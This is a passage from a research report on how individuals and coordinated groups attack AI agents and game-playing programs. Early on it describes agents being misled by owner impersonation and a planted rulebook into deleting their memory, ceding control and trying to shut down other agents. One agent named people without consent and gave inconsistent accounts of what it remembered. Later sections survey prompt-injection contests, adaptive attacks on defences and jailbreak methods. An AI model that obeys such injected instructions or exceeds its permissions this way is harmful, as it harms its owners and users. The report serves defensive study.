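| Pose as the owner | The owner's display name, used in a channel where the agent knew the attacker's account | The same name in a new private channel |
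| Plant instructions | Instructions hidden in coded text, images and fake system messages | Instructions added to an online rulebook that an agent had helped to write |

The impersonation attack did the most damage to the agent. In the new channel, the false owner persuaded it to delete the files holding its memory and instructions and to hand over administrative control. The planted rulebook led an agent to remove people from the Discord server and try to shut down other agents.

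Agents also refused to forge the sender of an email and to alter stored messages. Someone emailed two of them claiming to be their real owner and saying that an impostor had taken over the owner's accounts. Both agents rejected the email. Shapira and colleagues consider this success fragile because the agents checked the story by asking the supposedly stolen Discord account. An impostor controlling that account would have given them the same reassurance.

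Most of these attacks involved one researcher at a time. The main advantage of having twenty was that they could try more approaches. Several people tried to impersonate the owner and failed before someone found that it worked in a new channel. In a test after the two weeks had ended, a researcher reused this method to make the same agent email all its contacts a false warning that someone was dangerous.

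Only one of the main cases describes two people putting pressure on the same agent. The agent had named six researchers in a public post without their consent. One of them complained, rejected each remedy the agent offered and demanded a bigger one. The agent deleted names from its memory and eventually agreed to leave the server. A second researcher then noticed that the agent had said it no longer had any record of the first researcher, but had admitted in a private chat that it knew who that was. This gave the first researcher another reason to complain.

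A group can easily compare what an agent tells different people, although a lone attacker with two accounts could do the same. The pressure also had limited effect, since the agent refused to erase its whole memory file and dropped its promise to leave as soon as its owner told it to stay.

Agents can also share information with each other. One researcher separately asked two agents to move a file. One refused and the other complied. When both later posted summaries in a shared channel, the agent that had refused warned the other that the requests looked like an attempt to probe their systems, and they agreed to be more cautious. But sharing information could also spread an attack. The agent with the planted rulebook sent the link to another agent without being asked.

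The eleven main cases and five failed attacks can't be used to calculate a success rate, because Shapira and colleagues were looking for weaknesses rather than estimating how common they were, and they did not record every failed attempt. One agent, Ash, appears in seven of the eleven main cases. It may have been easier to exploit, or more people may have tried. All the agents had very broad permissions, including unrestricted use of the command line, so the same attacks might have done less damage against a more tightly controlled agent.

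### Microsoft's Tay

Groups of people were attacking public chatbots long before these agents existed. In March 2016 Microsoft released Tay, a chatbot that talked to people on Twitter. Within a day, users got it to post hate speech. Microsoft suspended the account after more than 96,000 tweets, according to Wikipedia's *Tay (chatbot)*. That total doesn't give a failure rate, because it doesn't separate abusive posts from the rest or show how many people tried to provoke them.

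Microsoft blamed a "coordinated attack by a subset of people" but did not explain how the attack worked. According to PCWorld, many people believe that users told Tay to repeat offensive phrases and that Tay also learned those phrases. Statt reports in *Microsoft apologizes for ‘offensive and hurtful tweets’ from its AI bot* that people generally traced the attack to the message board 4chan.

A message board can spread a trick quickly, but each reader could then have used the one that worked on Tay without help from the others. If Tay learned the phrases, one person's abuse could also have affected what it said to others, and a crowd would have done more damage than the same people talking to separate copies. Without an account from Microsoft of how the attack worked, the case is weak evidence that the attackers did more to coordinate than share an idea.

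### Driverless taxis

In the clearest example of people acting together, 50 people went to a long dead-end street in San Francisco one evening in July 2025 and all ordered driverless taxis from Waymo at the same time. SFist (2025) reports that they didn't take the rides and that each paid a $5 no-show fee, or $250 in total. The organiser, software engineer Riley Walz, compared the event to a denial-of-service attack, in which many computers overwhelm a website with requests.

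Walz said the cars left after about ten minutes and that Waymo had handled the situation well (*Prankster jams San Francisco street with 50 driverless Waymo taxis*). Waymo shut down the service in the immediate area (Bedigan, 2025) and did not restore rides until the next morning (Hong, 2026, *A San Francisco ‘tech prankster’ got 50 Waymos ordered onto the same street*).

The stunt depended on timing. One order would have brought one car, so a lone attacker would have needed many accounts to get the same effect. Each order looked like an ordinary ride request, and as with the two partners in the coin game, only the combination revealed the plan. But the group exploited how the service dispatched cars, not how the cars drove, and a taxi company with human drivers might have ended up with the same traffic jam. One success also doesn't show how often another group could repeat it.

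An earlier campaign against driverless cars needed much less coordination. In July 2023, a group called Safe Street Rebel encouraged people in San Francisco to stop empty driverless cars by placing traffic cones on their hoods. The "Week of Cone" came just before a hearing on whether Waymo and its rival Cruise could expand their services, according to Fortune (2023). The group organised the timing and publicity, but one person with one cone could stop a car. Waymo could guard against another mass order by limiting how many cars it sends to one street, but that limit would not prevent people from stopping cars with cones.

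## Red-team competitions: many people attacking the same agents

Public red-team contests can give a failure rate, unlike the newsroom trial and *Agents of Chaos*. The organisers write a fixed set of scenarios, each with an AI agent, simulated tools and something the agent must not do, such as showing one patient another's medical records. They define what counts as a successful attack, offer prizes and log every attempt.

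Contestants mostly use *prompt injection*, text intended to make an agent break its rules. They either send the text to the agent themselves (a direct attack) or put it in something the agent will read while it works, such as an email or a web page (an indirect attack).

The share of attempts that succeed is an average over all participants, including beginners. Whether anyone succeeded in a scenario is a better indicator of worst-case performance. The two measures can differ greatly for the same agent.

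### The Agent Red Teaming Challenge

From 8 March to 6 April 2025, the security company Gray Swan ran a contest on its Arena website with a prize pool of $171,800. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (Zou, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes 44 scenarios, released in four weekly waves. The agents ran on 22 language models, whose names the contestants could not see. AI judges ruled first on each entry, and experts from government AI institutes settled appeals.

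Almost 2,000 people made about 1.8 million attempts and succeeded more than 62,000 times, or about 3.4% of the time. Success rates for individual models ranged from 1.5% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended reasoning to 6.7% for Llama 3.3 70B. Yet contestants succeeded at least once against every model in every scenario where they attacked it.

Indirect attacks succeeded 27.1% of the time, compared with 5.7% for direct attacks. The average across all categories was 12.7%, nearly twice the success rate against the most vulnerable model, so these figures must be based on a different count of attempts than the rates by model.

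A later contest on the same site may explain the difference. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) report in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* that contestants could see how an agent responded before deciding whether to submit the attack for judging. They made 271,588 attempts, submitted 67,634 of them and succeeded with 8,648. That is 3.2% of attempts but 12.8% of submissions, so a success rate is hard to interpret unless the organisers also report the denominator.

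### One attempt and a hundred attempts

After the 2025 contest, Zou and colleagues selected 4,700 successful attacks and replayed them against 19 models, including two that had not been in the contest. A single attack per scenario broke most models in 20% to 60% of the scenarios, and ten attacks per scenario broke most models in nearly all of them.

Every attack in the set had already worked against some model, so these numbers are closer to what a group could do if its members shared their discoveries than to a newcomer's chances.

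For someone starting from nothing, a simple formula gives a rough idea. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability *p*, the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*.

At a success rate of 1.5% per attempt, the lowest in the 2025 contest, this gives a 14% chance of at least one success in 10 attempts and 78% in 100. At 6.7%, the chances are 50% and 99.9%.

Real attempts are not independent, and some scenarios are much harder than others. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.6, a safety report released in February 2026, gives success rates for up to 200 attempts. According to VentureBeat, a single attack on an agent that operated a graphical interface succeeded 17.8% of the time without added safeguards. The formula would give 86% after 10 attempts and near certainty after 200. The actual rate after 200 was 78.6%, or 57.1% with safeguards, so repeated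 attempts helped a great deal but did not always succeed. In a restricted coding environment, the same model withstood all 200 attempts.

Claude Opus 4.5 shows the same unevenness in the contest that Dziemian and colleagues describe. Contestants succeeded in 0.5% of about 12,000 attempts against it. If they had spread those attempts evenly over the 37 scenarios in the main rounds, and the scenarios had been equally hard, they should have broken about 30 of them, but they broke 13. The risk is therefore lower than 0.5% in most scenarios and higher in a few.

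Successes against each model rose roughly in proportion to attempts throughout that contest, but contestants weren't necessarily finding new weaknesses. They could reuse an attack that worked, and the organisers removed only exact duplicates, so a developer can't tell from the number of successes how many separate weaknesses an agent has. In a sample of the successful attacks, Dziemian and colleagues found a group of 63 nearly identical ones that together covered 21 scenarios and nine models. Zorz (2026), in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection*, warns that a larger collection of attacks may be one attack repeated, and reports that training on more attacks left agents easier to hijack.

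### Attacks that carry over to other models

Attacks found on robust models tend to work on weaker ones, but attacks found on weaker models work much less often on robust ones. Attacks that had beaten OpenAI's o3 worked 56% of the time when Zou and colleagues replayed them against Llama 3.3 70B, while attacks that had beaten the Llama model worked only 10% of the time against o3. Attacks were also unreliable when replayed against the models they had originally beaten, with average success rates between 31% and 60%.

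Dziemian and colleagues replayed 2,679 attacks against 15 models. The 44 that had beaten Claude Opus 4.5 worked between 44% and 81% of the time against each of the other models. None of those that had beaten the open-weight model Qwen3 VL worked against Opus 4.5. However, 44 attacks is a small sample, and contestants could adapt a successful attack from one model to another, which may make attacks look more transferable.

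A group that wanted to attack many agents might therefore do best to start with the hardest one. At the contest's rates, a successful attack on Opus 4.5 took about 200 attempts on average, compared with about 12 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, the easiest model to break. But an attack that worked on the hardest agent would probably work on almost all the others too. By contrast, the Go adversary trained against KataGo rarely beat other programs.

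More capable models were only slightly harder to break. Zou and colleagues compared each model's score on GPQA, a test of graduate-level science questions, with how often replayed attacks succeeded against it. The correlation was −0.31, which accounts for only about a tenth of the variation in attack success between models. Dziemian and colleagues found the same correlation for the newer models in their contest, but it was not statistically significant because there were so few models.

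A model's developer seems to affect its robustness more than its general capability does. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Kimi K2 both score around 85% on GPQA, but contestants succeeded in 8.5% of attempts against Gemini and 4.8% against Kimi. Within the Claude family, larger models were harder to break, with attack success rates of 1.3% for Haiku 4.5, 1.0% for Sonnet 4.5 and 0.5% for Opus 4.5.

### Fixed tests, automated attackers and paid contestants

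Contests are slow and expensive to run, so developers often test a defence against a fixed list of known attacks. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) examined how much such tests miss by attacking 12 published defences with methods that adjust to the defence. Attack success rates were originally reported as near zero for most of these defences, but more than 90% of the new attacks succeeded against most of the 12.

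In one set of experiments, an automated attacker had up to 800 tries at each of 80 tasks and revised its attack based on the results. The table compares its results with those of a fixed attack on the same tasks. PIGuard is a filter meant to detect attacks before they reach the model.

| Model | Added defence | Fixed attack succeeded | Automated attacker succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | None | 30% | 100% |
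| Gemini 2.5 Pro | PIGuard | 0% | 71% |
| GPT-5 Mini | None | 0% | 75% |
| GPT-5 Mini | PIGuard | 0% | 49% |

The fixed attack never beat GPT-5 Mini, with or without the filter, so a developer who relied on that attack would have missed both the model's weakness and the filter's benefit, which the automated attacker revealed. The filter also reduced the share of ordinary tasks that Gemini completed from 74% to 39%.

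Nasr and colleagues also ran a contest with more than 500 participants and $20,000 in prizes. People and the automated attacker faced 29 of the same combinations of task, model and defence:

| Attacker | Combinations broken |
|---|---|
| All contestants together | 100% |
| Best contestant who tried all 29 | 75% |
| Automated attacker | 69% |

Only three people tried all 29 combinations, and the automated attacker did better than two of them. Nasr and colleagues caution that the comparison with the whole crowd is uneven, because hundreds of people could try each combination while the automated attacker got a single run. They expect several runs would have improved its result considerably.

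The contestants were also at a disadvantage, since nobody told them which defences they faced, or even that there were any. Against one defence, the automated attacker's success rate rose from 76% to 95% when it had full details of how the defence worked. People who could study a deployed agent's published defences might therefore do better than these contestants.

Success per attempt was a poor guide to whether a defence helped. Contestants succeeded in 23.8% of their submissions against Gemini 2.5 Flash with a filter called PromptGuard, compared with 9.3% without it. A filter that only blocks text should not make a model easier to attack. The higher rate more likely came from the contest's scoring, which gave more points for shorter successful attacks. People who had found a successful attack therefore had a reason to keep submitting new versions, and each version that worked raised the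 rate.

### Contests and system cards in 2026

The newest models do very well against the attacks collected in 2025. *Prompt Injection Robustness*, an unofficial summary of Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, reports an attack success rate of 0.1% after one attempt and still near zero after 100 on a test built from the Agent Red Teaming Challenge. In June 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos 5 had the best result so far on a Gray Swan test of prompt injection. OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (2026) says that its latest models have saturated the commonly used robustness tests, which is one reason OpenAI trained an automated attacker.

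Low scores like these may reflect real progress, but they may also reflect familiarity with old kinds of attack. KataGo similarly learned to stop earlier adversaries and then lost to retrained ones. Live contests are a better check because the attackers can change their methods.

Gray Swan's Hazard Hunt, which ran from 16 to 27 November 2026, is the most recent competition. According to Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, 4,508 people sent 5.7 million messages and succeeded 157,308 times. Attempts succeeded least often against OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Terra (0.3%) and most often against Nemotron 3.5 Super VL (11.4%).

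| Contest | People | Models | Attempts | Success per attempt | Range across models |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent Red Teaming Challenge, 2025 | Almost 2,000 | 22 | 1.8 million | 3.4% | 1.5–6.7% |
| Indirect Prompt Injection Arena, published 2026 | 464 | 13 | 271,588 | 3.2% | 0.5–8.5% |
| Hazard Hunt, November 2026 | 4,508 | 26 | 5.7 million | 2.8% | 0.3–11.4% |

The overall rate has barely changed, but models may still be improving. The contests used different scenarios, Hazard Hunt counts each message as an attempt, and later contestants may be better at attacking. The lowest rate has fallen by a factor of five since 2025, while some models remain easy to break, so an average across models offers little help in choosing one.

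A persistent attacker can succeed even if only 0.3% of attempts work. If attempts were independent, 1,000 of them would have a 95% chance of producing at least one success, and the average Hazard Hunt contestant sent more than 1,200 messages.

However, only 1,179 of the 4,508 contestants, or 26%, broke anything at all. At the overall success rate of 2.8% per message, someone of average ability would have had a 94% chance of succeeding at least once in 100 messages. Many people must therefore have given up early or been much worse than average. An agent could be safe from most members of the public and still fail regularly against a few hundred of them.

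### What the prizes reward

Contest prizes usually go to individuals. The 2025 contest paid people for the number of successful attacks, for speed, and for being first to break a model. In the contest run by Nasr and colleagues, the top scorer won $8,000, and the person with the shortest successful attack in each challenge won $200. A contestant who shared a working attack before the deadline would have given rivals a chance to shorten it and win the $200 themselves.

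Some sharing probably happens anyway. The Arena's Discord channel had about 15,000 members in October 2026 (Kahn 2026, *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest*). Gray Swan also published the methods of one of the top scorers in the 2025 contest, but only after the contest ended. Its private contests involve nondisclosure agreements, which presumably restrict sharing further.

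The attacks hint that people did not work together much. Dziemian and colleagues identified five groups of near-identical attacks that worked across several models and scenarios. Four of the groups each came from one person. The fifth came from nine people, who may have shared the attack or just known the same technique.

Contests may therefore measure the best of many individuals rather than a team. In the results from Nasr and colleagues, the contestants together broke every combination, while the best person who tried every combination broke 75%. Having more attackers could produce a gap this large without any teamwork, since three people who each broke 75% independently would break 98% between them. The gap shows the value of having many attackers, but it isn't evidence that letting them communicate helps.

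In the 2025 contest, the number of attackers may have mattered little by the end. Gray Swan's leaderboard lists several people tied at 924 successes, which is exactly 44 scenarios times 21 models. Each of them may therefore have broken every combination that counted for the ranking. If so, a team could have finished sooner but could not have scored higher.

Zou and colleagues say that separate leaderboards encourage a variety of strategies and attract people of different skill levels. Nasr and colleagues rewarded short attacks so that contestants would keep improving their attacks. Dziemian and colleagues hid the models' names and showed the models to each contestant in a different random order to spread attention evenly. They plan to repeat their contest with new scenarios and models because fixed tests go out of date quickly. Zou (2025) argues in *Current State of AI Agent Security* that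 fixed tests also create a false sense of security. The US standards agency NIST, whose AI centre helped analyse the contest, values such events partly because they provide data for later evaluations.

Prizes also help keep people involved. Matt Fredrikson, Gray Swan's chief executive, told Kahn that fewer people are now able and willing to attack the strongest models, because attacking agents takes more technical skill than attacking chatbots did. In October 2026, Gray Swan relaunched the Arena with training for beginners and a $300,000 contest sponsored by Anthropic, Meta, Google DeepMind and Reflection AI. If prizes went to teams, organisers might get fewer independent ideas for the same money and would have to work out who deserved the credit.

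None of these contests gave teams and individuals the same scenarios and number of attempts, so none measured the benefit of coordination. Their rules also exclude some ways a group could cause harm. In the contest that Dziemian and colleagues describe, each attack went into a prepared conversation, and the agent had one turn to respond. Contestants could not wear down a shared agent over several days, as the journalists may have done with Claudius, or act at the same moment, as the people who ordered 50 driverless taxis did.

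## Explanations for why average strength does not protect a system

KataGo lost to a program that novices can beat, and OpenAI Five lost ten games in a row to one team. At least six explanations could account for failures like these. A strong system may have weaknesses because training gives rare losses little weight, because self-play explores too little, because the game contains cycles, or because the network has learned a faulty rule. People may be able to find and reuse those weaknesses because the system stays fixed while they keep learning. A coalition can also sometimes beat a system that has made no mistakes.

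### Rare losses cost little in training

A program trained to win as often as possible gains almost nothing by fixing a weakness that seldom comes up. Suppose that one line of play always beats the program but arises in only one of every 100,000 training games. Learning to counter it would raise the win rate by at most 0.001 percentage points, so even a slightly better opening would raise it more.

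If a system loses because the losing line is rare in its training, making that line common should fix the weakness. KataGo's history partly fits this explanation. After its developer started a small share of its training games from ring positions, the original adversary stopped winning. Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2024) got a similar result in *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* with language models that classify text, for example as spam or not. They repeatedly attacked the models and added the attacked examples to the training data. After five rounds, the attack's success rate on several tasks had dropped from above 90% to below 20%.

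Rare losses have little effect on a system's average results, which can explain why KataGo had not learned to defend its rings of stones by 2022. It does not explain why KataGo learned so narrowly afterwards. Ring attacks were common in the nine rounds of training that Tseng and colleagues gave it, and new adversaries still won with other rings.

The explanation also fits the poker programs poorly, because they were trained to approach an equilibrium. This guards against the worst case, but only in a simplified version of poker.

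### Self-play explores a small part of the game

Self-play can miss a weakness if neither side ever makes the moves that expose it. Tseng and colleagues suspect that this happened in Go, because a program has little reason to explore when its opponent reasons the same way. A program that wrongly rates its ring of stones as safe will also rate an attack on such a ring as pointless when it plays the other side.

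More varied opponents should uncover more weaknesses, and OpenAI found this when it trained GPT-Red, a language model that writes prompt injections. GPT-Red learned by attacking other models while they learned to resist. In early experiments with a single defender, the attacker often settled on one narrow type of attack. With many defenders, it had to look for each one's particular weakness. OpenAI also trained an early version against nine frozen defenders, and attacks that beat one did not always work on the others.

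However, unfamiliar play is usually harmless. Scripts that made odd moves stopped working against KataGo once it searched four steps ahead. Training against varied opponents has failed to remove weaknesses in at least one case. The Street Fighter league included opponents trained to find flaws, and new adversaries still beat its best agents easily.

The evidence that self-play makes Go programs vulnerable comes mostly from ruling out other causes. Attacking an equally strong program that had learned in some other way would be a more direct test.

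### Cycles and the spinning top

A program can raise its rating without fixing a weakness if the game contains cycles, as rock-paper-scissors does. *Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops* (Czarnecki, Gidel and colleagues, 2020) gives a reason to expect this problem to fade as players improve. It models a game's strategies as a spinning top, in which height represents strength and width represents the amount of cycling among strategies of similar strength. The top is narrow at the bottom, where players lose to nearly everyone, wide in the middle, where different styles beat one another, and narrow again near perfect play, where style matters much less than skill.

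The middle can be very wide. Czarnecki and colleagues prove this with artificial strategies that use their opening moves to signal an identity number. Each strategy reads its opponent's number, looks up the pair in a table that specifies who should win, and loses on purpose if it is the designated loser. The table can specify any pattern of results, including one long cycle. Go players could signal through the order in which they fill their own half of the board, which allows a cycle of at least 2¹⁰⁰⁰ strategies. Nobody would play this way in practice, so the proof shows only that such cycles exist.

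Czarnecki and colleagues looked for cycles among more ordinary strategies in nine games. For most of the games, they generated about 1,000 computer players that searched to different depths. They calculated an equilibrium among the players, put every player that appeared in it into the top group, then removed that group and repeated the process with the rest. A large group means that many players of similar strength beat one another in cycles, and the largest groups appeared at middling strength.

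Human games show the same pattern. *Measuring the Non-Transitivity in Chess* (2021) reports that cycles were most common at middle ratings in games played on the website Lichess in 2020. *JiangJun* (2023) reports the same for more than 10,000 games of xiangqi, or Chinese chess.

The theory also explains why developers train against groups of opponents. A learner that has to beat every style at its own level cannot improve its results just by cycling from one style to another. When Czarnecki and colleagues simulated training among their computer players, learners with few opponents kept cycling, while those with enough opponents almost always reached the strongest strategy.

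KataGo is far stronger than any human, so it should be near the narrow upper end of the spinning top. Yet the adversary that Wang and colleagues trained beats KataGo and loses to novices, who lose to KataGo, so the three form a cycle. In the strictest version of the spinning-top theory, strategies form layers, and every strategy in a higher layer beats every strategy in a lower one. A cycle must then lie within a single layer, which would put KataGo in the same layer as the novices.

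A looser version of the claim still holds, because it requires only that each group as a whole does at least as well as the groups below it. KataGo may also be far from perfect play. But the supporting data could hardly have revealed a cycle like this one, because most of the players in the data, human or computer, had not trained to beat one particular opponent. The Go data also came from a 3-by-3 board, which is too small for anyone to surround a closed ring of stones from outside.

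Czarnecki and colleagues warn that a training algorithm can find a very weak strategy that still beats its target, and that cycles may cause more trouble for algorithms than for people. The spinning-top model may therefore describe ordinary opponents well but be a poor guide to the most damaging one.

Cycles are also an incomplete explanation. Whenever a weak player beats a strong program that beats everyone else, the results form a cycle. The cycle confirms that the program has a weakness but does not explain why training did not remove it.

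### A learned rule that fails on unusual cases

KataGo's developer proposed a more specific cause, which Tseng and colleagues tested. A convolutional network may learn to judge whether a group of stones is safe by working from one small area to the next, a method that fails on large groups. If so, a network that relates distant points directly should handle rings of stones better.

The vision transformer was such a network, and an adversary still won 78% of games against it. The transformer also misjudged ring positions on boards as small as 11 by 11, where the distances are much shorter. Convolution is therefore not the main cause, and distance alone probably isn't either.

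A broader version of the explanation is still plausible. The transformer may have learned its own faulty rule about which groups are safe, since self-play gave both types of network similar experience. KataGo's failure to learn the general defence against rings supports this. But researchers mostly infer the faulty rule from the failures it is supposed to explain. Identifying the rule inside the network and using it to predict new failures would provide stronger evidence.

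Language models can learn narrow defences too. Howe and colleagues trained their models to resist strings of characters that an attacker adds to the end of a text. The larger models also resisted most attacks inserted 90% of the way through the text, but no model reliably resisted attacks at the beginning. The models apparently learned a defence that depended partly on where the attack appeared.

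### A fixed system and people who keep learning

If people win because the system stays the same, they should do better with practice and worse when something important changes. The Capture the Flag testers won consistently on one map but only a quarter of their games when the map kept changing, which fits the prediction. But the agents' program stayed the same in both tests, so fixed surroundings may help attackers as much as a fixed program does.

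A system can stay fixed without becoming easy to beat. The Generals.io program stayed the same for two months with no sign of a reliable exploit. Occasional updates do not fully protect a system, since researchers kept finding attacks on new versions of KataGo. How fast a system learns relative to its opponents probably matters more than whether it ever changes. Libratus, which repaired gaps overnight, came closest to keeping up with its opponents, although it might have won without the repairs.

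This explanation also does not account for where weaknesses come from. No amount of practice against a perfect player of a two-player zero-sum game gives people a lasting advantage.

### Coalitions that can beat a perfect player

In the three-player coin game, two partners who share a hidden coin beat even a perfect third player. If a player lost because of a coalition's advantage, a stronger player in the same seat would have lost too, and the loss should disappear when the opponents cannot coordinate.

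Coalitions cannot explain KataGo's defeats or the exploitability of two-player poker programs, because each of those systems faced one opponent and a safe strategy existed. OpenAI Five controlled a whole team, so its opponents did not outnumber it. The coalition explanation applies to games like Diplomacy, in which six players can attack the seventh. But the Diplomacy matches did not test a group that had agreed to eliminate the AI, so the mathematical case for this explanation is much stronger than the evidence from real play.

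### Does greater capability bring robustness?

Wang and colleagues argue that capability alone is not enough for robustness, which developers have to work on separately. In *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming*, Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues (2025) are more optimistic about defence against human attackers. They had language models try to *jailbreak* one another, or get the target to answer harmful requests it should refuse. In more than 600 pairings, stronger models were better attackers, but their success rate dropped sharply once the target was more capable than the attacker.

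Their forecast uses scores on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning. If *a* is the attacker's score, *t* is the target's and *s* is the attack's success rate, then

logit(*s*) = 1.73 × [logit(*a*) − logit(*t*)] − 0.79,

where logit(*x*) = ln(*x*/(1 − *x*)). Panfilov and colleagues give a human attacker a score of 0.898. Against a target with the same score, the formula predicts success on about 31% of harmful requests, with up to 25 attempts at each. Against a target that scores 0.95 it predicts 11%, and against one that scores 0.99 less than 1%.

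The Go adversary is a counterexample from another field, because it beat a far more capable opponent. Panfilov and colleagues acknowledge that specialised training could make a weak model a much better attacker than its test score suggests. They also note that people reuse each new exploit on other tasks, whereas the forecast treats a human attacker's ability as fixed. Defensive training matters too, since four early Llama models were much harder to jailbreak than expected from their scores. In the 2025 agent contest, more capable models were only slightly harder to break.

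**Model size.** Howe and colleagues compared models with between 7.6 million and 11.6 billion parameters, the numbers that a network learns. Among models not trained against attacks, larger ones were not reliably more robust. On movie reviews, an attack succeeded almost every time against the smallest model and less than 20% of the time against the largest. But on spam, one model was easier to attack than another less than one-fiftieth its size.

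Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues (2026), in *Risk Under Pressure*, tested small models against three jailbreak methods. One uses the model's internal calculations to optimise a string of characters, one has a second model rewrite the request, and one uses stock templates. The table gives the share of harmful requests for which each method succeeded within ten steps:

| Model | Optimised string | Rewritten request | Templates |
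|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 0.5 billion parameters | 99% | 99% | 99% |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion parameters | 73% | 97% | 94% |
| Tulu 3, after learning from example answers | 31% | 42% | 50% |
| Tulu 3, after all its training | 54% | 79% | 90% |
| Qwen3, 4 billion parameters | 36% | 98% | 86% |
| Qwen3, with extra safety training | 67% | 75% | 83% |

Greater model size helped mainly against the optimised string. The computing needed to reach a 50% success rate rose 20-fold for that method and 2.8-fold for templates. Running a model with 14 times as many parameters takes about 14 times as much computing, which probably explains most of the 20-fold increase, rather than greater resistance to the attack. An attacker who could choose between the methods would use the templates.

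Later training sometimes undid earlier gains in robustness. Tulu 3 was most robust after it had learned from example answers, and further training made it easier to jailbreak. Extra safety training made Qwen3 harder to jailbreak with rewritten requests but easier to jailbreak with optimised strings. A developer who tested only one of these methods could have misjudged the training's overall effect.

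Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025), in *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness*, let two early OpenAI reasoning models think longer before answering. Many attacks then stopped working, although nobody had trained the models against them. Forty human attackers, who did not know which thinking-time setting they faced, needed an average of 11.0 attempts per success at the lowest setting and 22.6 at the highest. Each average covers only about 20 successes, so the true ratio could be quite far from two. The three settings in between showed no steady trend.

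More thinking did not reliably help when the rules were ambiguous, because attackers could find requests that the rules did not clearly forbid. An attacker may also be able to get a model to think less. *Get RICH or Die Scaling* (2025) proposes that extra thinking helps more when the parts of an attack resemble the training data. If so, extra thinking would help least against the unfamiliar attacks that an organised group might look for.

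Wu, Xiang and colleagues (2025), in *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?*, found similar benefits in openly available models. When they raised the thinking limit from 100 to 16,000 tokens (short pieces of text), the share of injected instructions that one model ignored rose from about 35% to about 75%. But the results reversed when they counted any unsafe text in the reasoning as a failure. By that measure, another model's robustness fell from about 90% to below 20%. Unsafe reasoning matters if attackers can read it or if the model acts while it is still thinking. Otherwise, a model that considers a bad instruction and then rejects it has behaved correctly.

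The largest gains came from training aimed directly at robustness. OpenAI trained GPT-5.6 on attacks from GPT-Red and reports that the model resisted 95.9% of attacks of one difficult type, compared with 5.2% for GPT-5.1. OpenAI trained it on the weaker half of a set of attacks, then tested it on the stronger half and on unfamiliar types of task, where it resisted between just over 50% and 89% of attacks. In scenarios from an earlier human contest, fewer than 4% of GPT-Red's attempts succeeded, even though GPT-Red could test and revise its attacks.

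These results are impressive, but GPT-Red had trained only against models up to GPT-5.5, so the defender, GPT-5.6, trained last. KataGo had the same advantage until researchers retrained their adversaries. Training GPT-Red against the finished GPT-5.6 would be a harder test.

Attackers benefit from more computing power too. Howe and colleagues found that when attacker and defender both doubled their computing power, the attacker did better at every model size they studied. The attacker's advantage shrank as models grew, so very large models might eventually take more computing power to attack than to defend, but this extrapolates from text classifiers with at most 12 billion parameters.

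Overall, the evidence supports Wang and colleagues' view that robustness needs separate work. Greater capability often makes that work more effective and can mean that attacks require more resources, but a developer cannot assume that a more capable model is safer.

### Which explanations apply to language-model agents

Language models learn mostly from text and from rewards for completing tasks, so self-play cannot be the general cause of their weaknesses. Self-play may even be part of the solution, as it was for GPT-5.6. But language models have a related problem of limited coverage, because no training set can include every email or web page an attacker might write. Two other explanations also apply to them, because neither depends on self-play or a zero-sum game: rare failures have little effect on average performance, and systems learn narrow rules. Language models also stay fixed between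 updates, so attackers can reuse a successful attack until the developer changes the model or its safeguards.

Cycles, in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, apply less well to deployed systems than to Go. Go players can swap sides, so any of them can play any other, but an attacker and an email agent do different jobs. The results of attacks on language models are also more consistent with a simple ranking than the results in Go. In the contests, attacks that broke the most robust agent worked fairly often on all the others, and OpenAI found that later versions of its attacker were almost always better against every version of the defender.

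Robustness is simpler in one respect in zero-sum games like Go. The opponent always wants the program to lose, so the program need not, in principle, give up ordinary strength to become robust. But an AI agent has to carry out some requests and refuse others that look much the same, so it can become safer by becoming less useful, as Gemini did with a filter against prompt injection.

The coalition proofs concern games in which the lone player must move and the opponents gain what that player loses. A deployed agent can often decline a request or check with its owner, so the proofs do not show that a coalition must be able to beat it. But an agent that serves the public cannot refuse everyone, and a group can disrupt it with ordinary requests, as happened with the mass order of Waymo taxis.

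## Designing tests for agents that will face coordinated people

The matches and contests leave open how much people gain by working together. To measure this, a test has to compare people who can communicate with similar people who cannot. Suppose that a company wants to run such a test on an agent that deals with an online shop's customers and can issue refunds. The evidence supports some of its choices better than others:

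| Choice | Proposal | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Who attacks | Groups of three who work alone, as a team, or as a team that shares a log with other teams | Judgement, because this comparison is the purpose of the test |
| Practice | 20 hours, with results after 1, 6 and 20 hours | Evidence that practice matters, but the hours are a judgement |
| Information | Whatever the public can find out, plus full details for a few extra groups | Evidence from attacks on published defences |
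| Changes to the agent | None during a round, repairs between rounds | Strong evidence from Go |
| Situations | The same for half the groups, changing for the rest | Evidence from one small test in Capture the Flag |
| Instructions | The same for every group, and public | Evidence from AI attackers only |

### Teams and people working alone

Three people are more likely to succeed than one, even if they never speak. The company should therefore compare each team with three people who work alone, and count those three as successful if any of them succeeds. If 20% of people can get a false refund on their own, then 1 − 0.8³, or 49%, of groups of three will include at least one person who can. Communication has therefore added almost nothing if teams succeed 50% of the time, even though that is more than double the rate for one person.

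Some teams should also share a log of every attempt and its result. This tests whether discoveries spread, which OpenAI Five's public Arena left unclear.

Random assignment keeps the groups comparable, but strangers may cooperate less well than friends or members of a long-standing online community. The test may therefore underestimate what established groups can do. Team members should split any prize equally, because individual prizes give people a reason to keep discoveries to themselves.

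Some attacks, such as the mass order of driverless taxis, need several people to deal with the same service. Team members should therefore be able to contact one running copy of the refund agent under different names, and the agent should keep whatever memory it would have in normal use. The three people who work alone should share a copy too, so that the company can separate the effect of communication from the effect of sharing an agent.

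### Practice, information and repairs

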